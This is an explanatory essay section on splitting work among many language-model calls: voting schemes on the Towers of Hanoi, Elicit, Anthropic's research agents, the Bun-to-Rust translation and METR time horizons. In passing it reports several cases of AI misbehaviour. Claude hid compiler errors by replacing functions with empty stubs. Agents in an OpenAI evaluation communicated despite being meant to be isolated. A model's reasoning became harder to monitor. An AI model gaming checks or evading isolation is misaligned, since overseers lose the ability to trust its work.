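Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to reach the reliability that the arithmetic requires. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution in a single call did well up to five or six disks and then almost always failed.

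Meyerson and colleagues gave every move its own set of calls. Each call receives the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy, and must return the next move and the resulting position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, unless the previous move moved that disk. In that case, the call should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

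They kept asking for answers to each step until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls agree on the same alternative, which is the worst case, the step comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of solving the full puzzle, calculated with this formula and assuming that errors are independent.

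| Chance that one call is right | Lead needed (*k*) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

With calls that are right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A simple majority of three gives about a 5% chance with almost the same number of calls. Requiring a lead works better because more calls are made when the answers disagree, which happens so rarely that it adds very few calls overall. But the number of calls needed rises quickly as *p* approaches 50%, and below that the method can settle on the wrong answer.

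The size of the steps matters even more. The expected-cost formula implies that calls producing 1,000 moves each, at 99.9% accuracy per move, would cost about 2.7 times as much as single-move calls. At 10,000 moves per call, the cost would be roughly 22,000 times as high, because two sequences that long almost never match, so votes for any one sequence rarely accumulate.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, and required a lead of three votes. They discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Confused replies tended to be long. In one case, the model misread which disk was on top, found three legal moves when the instructions said there would be one, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared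 with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves were decided after three votes, and the number still undecided fell steeply with each further round.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to decide. Many calls misread the list of disks on one peg, taking the first number for the top disk when it was the bottom one. They then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules didn't allow. These calls recorded the resulting position in two ways, so the program counted them as two candidates and split the votes for the illegal move. The correct answer eventually took the lead, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues asked for more votes.

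Shared errors like this make the simple calculation unreliable. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. If errors were independent, the full run should have had only one or two steps where the first two votes were both wrong. It had many more when they kept the long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies removed some of the shared errors, but not all. They suggest rewording the prompt between tries, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't cause the same error in every vote.

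The result is impressive as a test of reliability, but the researchers supplied the decomposition. They decided what counted as a step and included the rule to follow in every call, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. They acknowledge that a short program could do the same job, and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. Stuhlmüller's universality argument also doesn't explain how to find a decomposition.

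Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test in which the system found its own ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process could repeat several levels down. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards factored cognition, which needs systems that can find their own splits, although any model will have seen long multiplication many times in training.

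### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

A model that splits a problem has two extra jobs, dividing it and combining the answers. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) works out when splitting can be worthwhile. If a wrong part always spoils the result, the chance of dividing correctly times the chance of combining correctly must be greater than the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Each part must also be easier than the whole.

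For example, suppose a model divides a problem correctly 97% of the time and combines the answers correctly 95% of the time. Even if it answers every part perfectly, splitting succeeds only about 92% of the time, so it can't beat a model that solves the problem directly 93% of the time. If the problem is harder and the direct success rate is 60%, splitting can help. With the same rates for dividing and combining, and five parts that each succeed 96% of the time, the model solves the whole problem about 75% of the time.

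In their method, the model decides whether a problem is simple enough to solve directly. If not, it writes sub-problems for other calls, which may split them again. The prompt states that each call will receive only its own sub-problem, so the model has to include everything that call needs. When one sub-problem depends on the answer to another, the model writes a label in place of that answer, and a program fills in the answer later. Ought used pointers to unfinished answers in a similar way in *Patchwork*.

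Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3 70B, on 100 problems at each level of difficulty. The methods that didn't split the task could try several times and choose the most consistent answer, so that they used a similar amount of computation. One task was to pick a letter from each word in a list. When the prompt included examples of that same task, splitting started to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the examples came only from unrelated tasks, splitting overtook chain of thought between 10 and 20 words.

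Another task was to replace every word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, where the second step depends on the first. Splitting this task began to do better than a single call when the list had between five and seven words. Below these thresholds, splitting did no better or even did worse. Experiments on human estimates had found a similar pattern. A stronger model can presumably handle longer lists in a single call, so these thresholds will rise as models improve.

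The combining call can sometimes produce a correct answer despite a bad split, because it receives the parent problem along with the sub-answers and is prompted to correct any mistakes. In some cases it ignored the sub-answers and solved the problem directly. This improves the results, but it means a correct final answer doesn't prove that the sub-answers were useful.

A more practical reason to split a task is to handle long texts. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a program stores the text outside the model, and the model writes code to search it, open parts of it and send passages to new calls of itself. Like a pointer, this lets the model work with a text without reading it all at once. The system handled inputs about 100 times longer than the model's limit, and also did better than a single call on shorter ones. Storing the text outside the model was enough to get past the length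 limit, even without new calls. Passing parts to new calls helped most when the answer depended on information from all over the text.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares tasks that divide easily with tasks that have to be done in order. Single agents and several kinds of team had the same limits on computation. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures at the same time, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems, which fits the thresholds for splitting lists.

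Splitting worked on the Towers of Hanoi, even though every move depends on the one before, because the position of 20 disks fits into a single line of text and the next call needs only that line, the last move and the rule. Ought's programmers also worked in sequence, but they sometimes had to read ten pages of notes before they could start. When the necessary information doesn't fit into a short message, dividing the work means either leaving something out or spending much of the budget on explanations. Teams in the planning task used the same budget for communication and for the work.

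## What products and agent systems have kept of the idea

Several products now split work among many model calls, though few of their developers set out to follow Ought's definition of factored cognition. A product keeps more of the idea if its steps are small and self-contained, a person could do each one, and someone checks each one. The first two criteria come from the definition, and the other two come from Ought's hope that people could supervise the work.

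### Elicit

Elicit, a research assistant that Ought built and that is now a separate company, has stayed closest to the original plan. In 2021, Ought took some building blocks of research, such as searching, summarising and classifying, made each one a task for a language model, and connected the tasks in a workflow for reviewing literature. About 1,500 people a month were soon using it. The designers divided the work into tasks, though Ought thought a system could eventually do that itself.

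Suppose a doctor wants to know whether iron supplements reduce tiredness. A search returns 500 papers, and she sets five criteria, one of which is that the study must be a randomised trial. If a separate model call checks each paper against each criterion, that makes 2,500 small judgements. If 40 papers pass and she wants ten facts from each, that's another 400. Judging whether a study was a randomised trial requires only the paper and the criterion, and a research assistant could do it in a few minutes. The doctor can open any paper and check a judgement herself.

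An Elicit user can't check papers that the search never found. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching*, a 2025 preprint, reports a test in which Elicit was used to search for the studies in four published reviews. Elicit found 37.9% of them on average, with results ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, while the original searches had found 93.5%.

However, on average, 39.6% of the papers Elicit returned belonged in the review, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. At those rates, with 100 relevant studies to find, Elicit would return about 96 papers, 38 of them relevant, while a traditional search would return about 1,240, 94 of them relevant. Elicit also found some suitable studies that the original searches had missed. The preprint concluded that Elicit could not yet replace traditional searching.

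The small steps after the search can't fix this. Every judgement on the doctor's screen may be correct while 62 of the 100 studies are missing, and none of them would make her suspect that. The first worker in the bathtub example would have the same problem if she forgot to ask about the gaps between the coins.

Elicit now runs keyword queries, which anyone can repeat with the same results, alongside a semantic search for papers with a related meaning. It can gather up to 40,000 papers and keeps a record of the searches. The new version also supports PRISMA 2020, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, including documented reasons for excluding papers and two reviews of every paper. In May 2026, Elicit described the product as "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step". That is close to what Ought meant by process supervision, although Elicit promises only that people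 can check the steps.

Elicit's own results are much better than those in the 2025 preprint. Using 994 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful medical reviews, Elicit reports 95% for finding the relevant studies, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. If the first three figures are the shares of relevant studies kept at each stage, and the errors are independent, about 91% of relevant studies pass all three. A year earlier, Elicit had reported screening 94% of papers correctly, and its newsletter gave an extraction accuracy of 94% to 99%.

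A 2026 conference poster, *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review*, gives nearly the same figures and probably describes the same evaluation. According to the poster, the evaluation used far fewer reviews for the later stages than for the search: 108 for abstracts, 74 for full texts and 28 for extraction. An independent repeat of the 2025 comparison would be better evidence that the new search works.

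The poster also reports that the abstract screen correctly rejected 92.5% of unsuitable papers. If a search gathers 40,000 papers and 100 of them are suitable, about 3,000 unsuitable papers will pass the screen along with 97 suitable ones. Few people will check all of those by hand, so a model also does the next stage of screening.

Having two reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. One option is to pair Elicit with a person, which *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) tested on 602 data points from 43 studies. Where the two disagree, someone can check the original study. Two calls to the same model are more likely to share a mistake, as many calls did on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

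Stuhlmüller had hoped for small component models, each with a narrow job, but Elicit appears to rely at least partly on large general-purpose models. In December 2025 it compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on extracting data and writing reports. In July 2026 it opened its tools to other companies' AI agents, and in August it introduced its own Research Agent. An agent presumably chooses more of the steps itself than a fixed workflow does. When an outside agent calls Elicit, the person who asked the question may never look at the steps.

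### A lead agent and its subagents

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature of Anthropic's AI model Claude in which the model decides how to divide the work. A lead agent reads the question and makes a plan. It saves the plan because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at once. Each subagent searches on its own and reports back, and the lead agent decides whether to create more. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

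On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 directing several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed.

Some of this gain probably came from doing more work. A single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic says groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. It also found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the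 older model's token budget.

At first, the lead agent delegated poorly, giving instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to give every subagent a goal, an answer format, advice on sources and clear limits. Ought's participants had to learn the same thing about writing questions for strangers.

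Anthropic's engineers also ended up with methods similar to two of Ought's, budgets and pointers. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the prompts now include rough budgets of one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. To keep findings from changing as they pass through the lead agent, subagents can save long results in a file and send back only a short reference, which works as a pointer.

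The subtasks are much larger than Ought's, though. A subagent may run a dozen searches, judge what it finds and change direction. Anthropic considers this freedom necessary because nobody can predict the steps of open-ended research. A person could do a subagent's job but might need hours.

Nobody checks each step either, so the evaluation is mostly what Ought calls outcome supervision. Another model scores the final report on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and people test the system on a sample of questions. The testers noticed a problem that the automatic scoring had missed, which was that early versions chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over better but more obscure sources. For agents that change files or data, Anthropic recommends judging the final state, or a few checkpoints along the way, because agents can reach the same goal by different routes.

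Anthropic said in 2025 that such groups of agents were a poor fit for work where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It also said that most programming offered fewer chances to work in parallel than research did. A year later, one of its engineers used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time on a single program.

### Translating a program in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves it to programmers to free memory at the right moment. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in doing this, and Rust's compiler rejects such mistakes in most code. Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

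Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 workflows then ran over 11 days. Some translated files, others fixed roughly 16,000 compiler errors, and later ones got the tests to pass.

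Most workflows repeated the same short cycle:

1. One copy of Claude writes or repairs a piece of code.
2. Two other copies review the change without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Their instructions are to assume that the code is wrong and find out why.
3. Another copy makes the corrections.

Sumner kept the reviewers separate because whoever writes code tends to want it accepted, which he thinks is as true of Claude as of people. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was about to use. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error. Isolation protects the reviewer from the author's justification, much as separate calls protected the sub-answers in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work from misleading hints.

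The result added about a million lines. Reading them at one line per second would take 280 hours, longer than the 264 hours the whole project took. Sumner read the guides and a lot of the code, and he checked that the reviewers were finding real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, Claude at first made some errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

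Sumner could leave most of the code unread because Bun already had an extensive test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one system, the suite made 1,386,826 separate checks. He made sure the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any, and merged the new version once they all passed. Willison (2026) later found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

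The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. He also lists 19 things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards. His team has since fixed them all.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line of Zig both updated a list of files and checked the result. The equivalent Rust line did the same during development, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the list was no longer updated there.

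Another regression looks like a failed hand-over. One copy of Claude didn't have the right size for a table of file names, so it used 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The original value was 2,048, and the smaller one reduced the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught the mistake.

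The project shows that many model calls can do a very large job, given a good method and a reliable way to test the result. This job was unusually easy to divide because the old program already specified what every part of the new one should do, and the average file had only about 370 lines. The original work of designing Bun would have been much harder to divide this way.

| System | Are the steps small? | Are they self-contained? | Could a person do each one? | Does anyone check each one? |
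|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's review workflow | Yes, often one question about one paper | Mostly | Yes, in minutes | The user can, but seldom will when there are thousands |
| Anthropic's research system | No, a subagent may run a dozen searches | Only if the lead agent explains the task fully | Yes, though it may take hours | No, a model scores the report and people test samples |
| The translation of Bun | Some are, such as a single compiler error | Partly, since they rely on shared guides | Yes, for an engineer who knows both languages | Two model calls do, and one engineer read part of the code |

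### What single models can do without dividing the work

Ought wanted short steps partly because it expected models to manage short tasks long before they could manage long ones. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, show how quickly the length of task that models can manage has grown. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

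METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on a third of 32-hour tasks, and on 80% of tasks that take a person four hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

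In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Sixteen hours equals 64 of the 15-minute turns in Ought's thought experiment. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

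METR excludes tasks that people could easily divide. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The relay players who spent 41 turns on one faulty program were bad at this kind of debugging. METR's paper attributes most of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, and a model can adapt to a mistake only if it still has access to what it did before.

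So a day or two of programming doesn't require a tree of 15-minute workers, which weakens the case for using short steps to make systems more capable. Trees may still be useful for larger jobs, but their pieces can be bigger. A year of full-time work divides into 8,000 tasks of 15 minutes, but only 125 tasks of 16 hours.

The horizon probably overstates what models can do in ordinary jobs, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic way to score the result. The estimates have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take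 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

Newer figures from inside OpenAI are lower. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that by October agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This would put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research closer to two or three hours than to 16 hours. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI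 can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

In November 2026, METR published results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They cover much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

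Ought wanted process supervision for these kinds of task because no automatic test can settle whether an answer is good. That reason for dividing the work still applies as models take on longer tasks, and it may even become stronger. When a model succeeds only half the time on 16-hour tasks, someone who can't test the result needs another way to tell whether it is good. If the work is divided into steps, she can start by inspecting those.

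### Isolation and hidden reasoning

Dividing work into steps helps with checking only if the steps affect each other solely through the messages passed between them. Unlike a plain model call, an agent that can write files or use a network has other ways to influence the agents working on other steps. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

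Agents can also interfere with each other by accident. Two minutes into the main run on Bun, one copy of Claude put unfinished changes aside, another brought them back and a third erased them, because they were all working in the same folder. The disk had no room for a separate folder for each copy, so Sumner divided them among four and banned the commands that had caused the trouble, but 16 copies still shared each folder. In Ought's experiments, the software controlled what each worker could see and do, which gives much stronger protection than an instruction to an agent.

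A single long-running model has no messages between workers for a supervisor to read, so the supervisor depends on the reasoning that the model writes down. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how much the model can do without writing any reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 by the end of the decade.

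Ought's workers had 15 minutes each. A tree built from Astra would still show every question and reply, but the model could do about as much thinking as one of those workers without writing any of it down.
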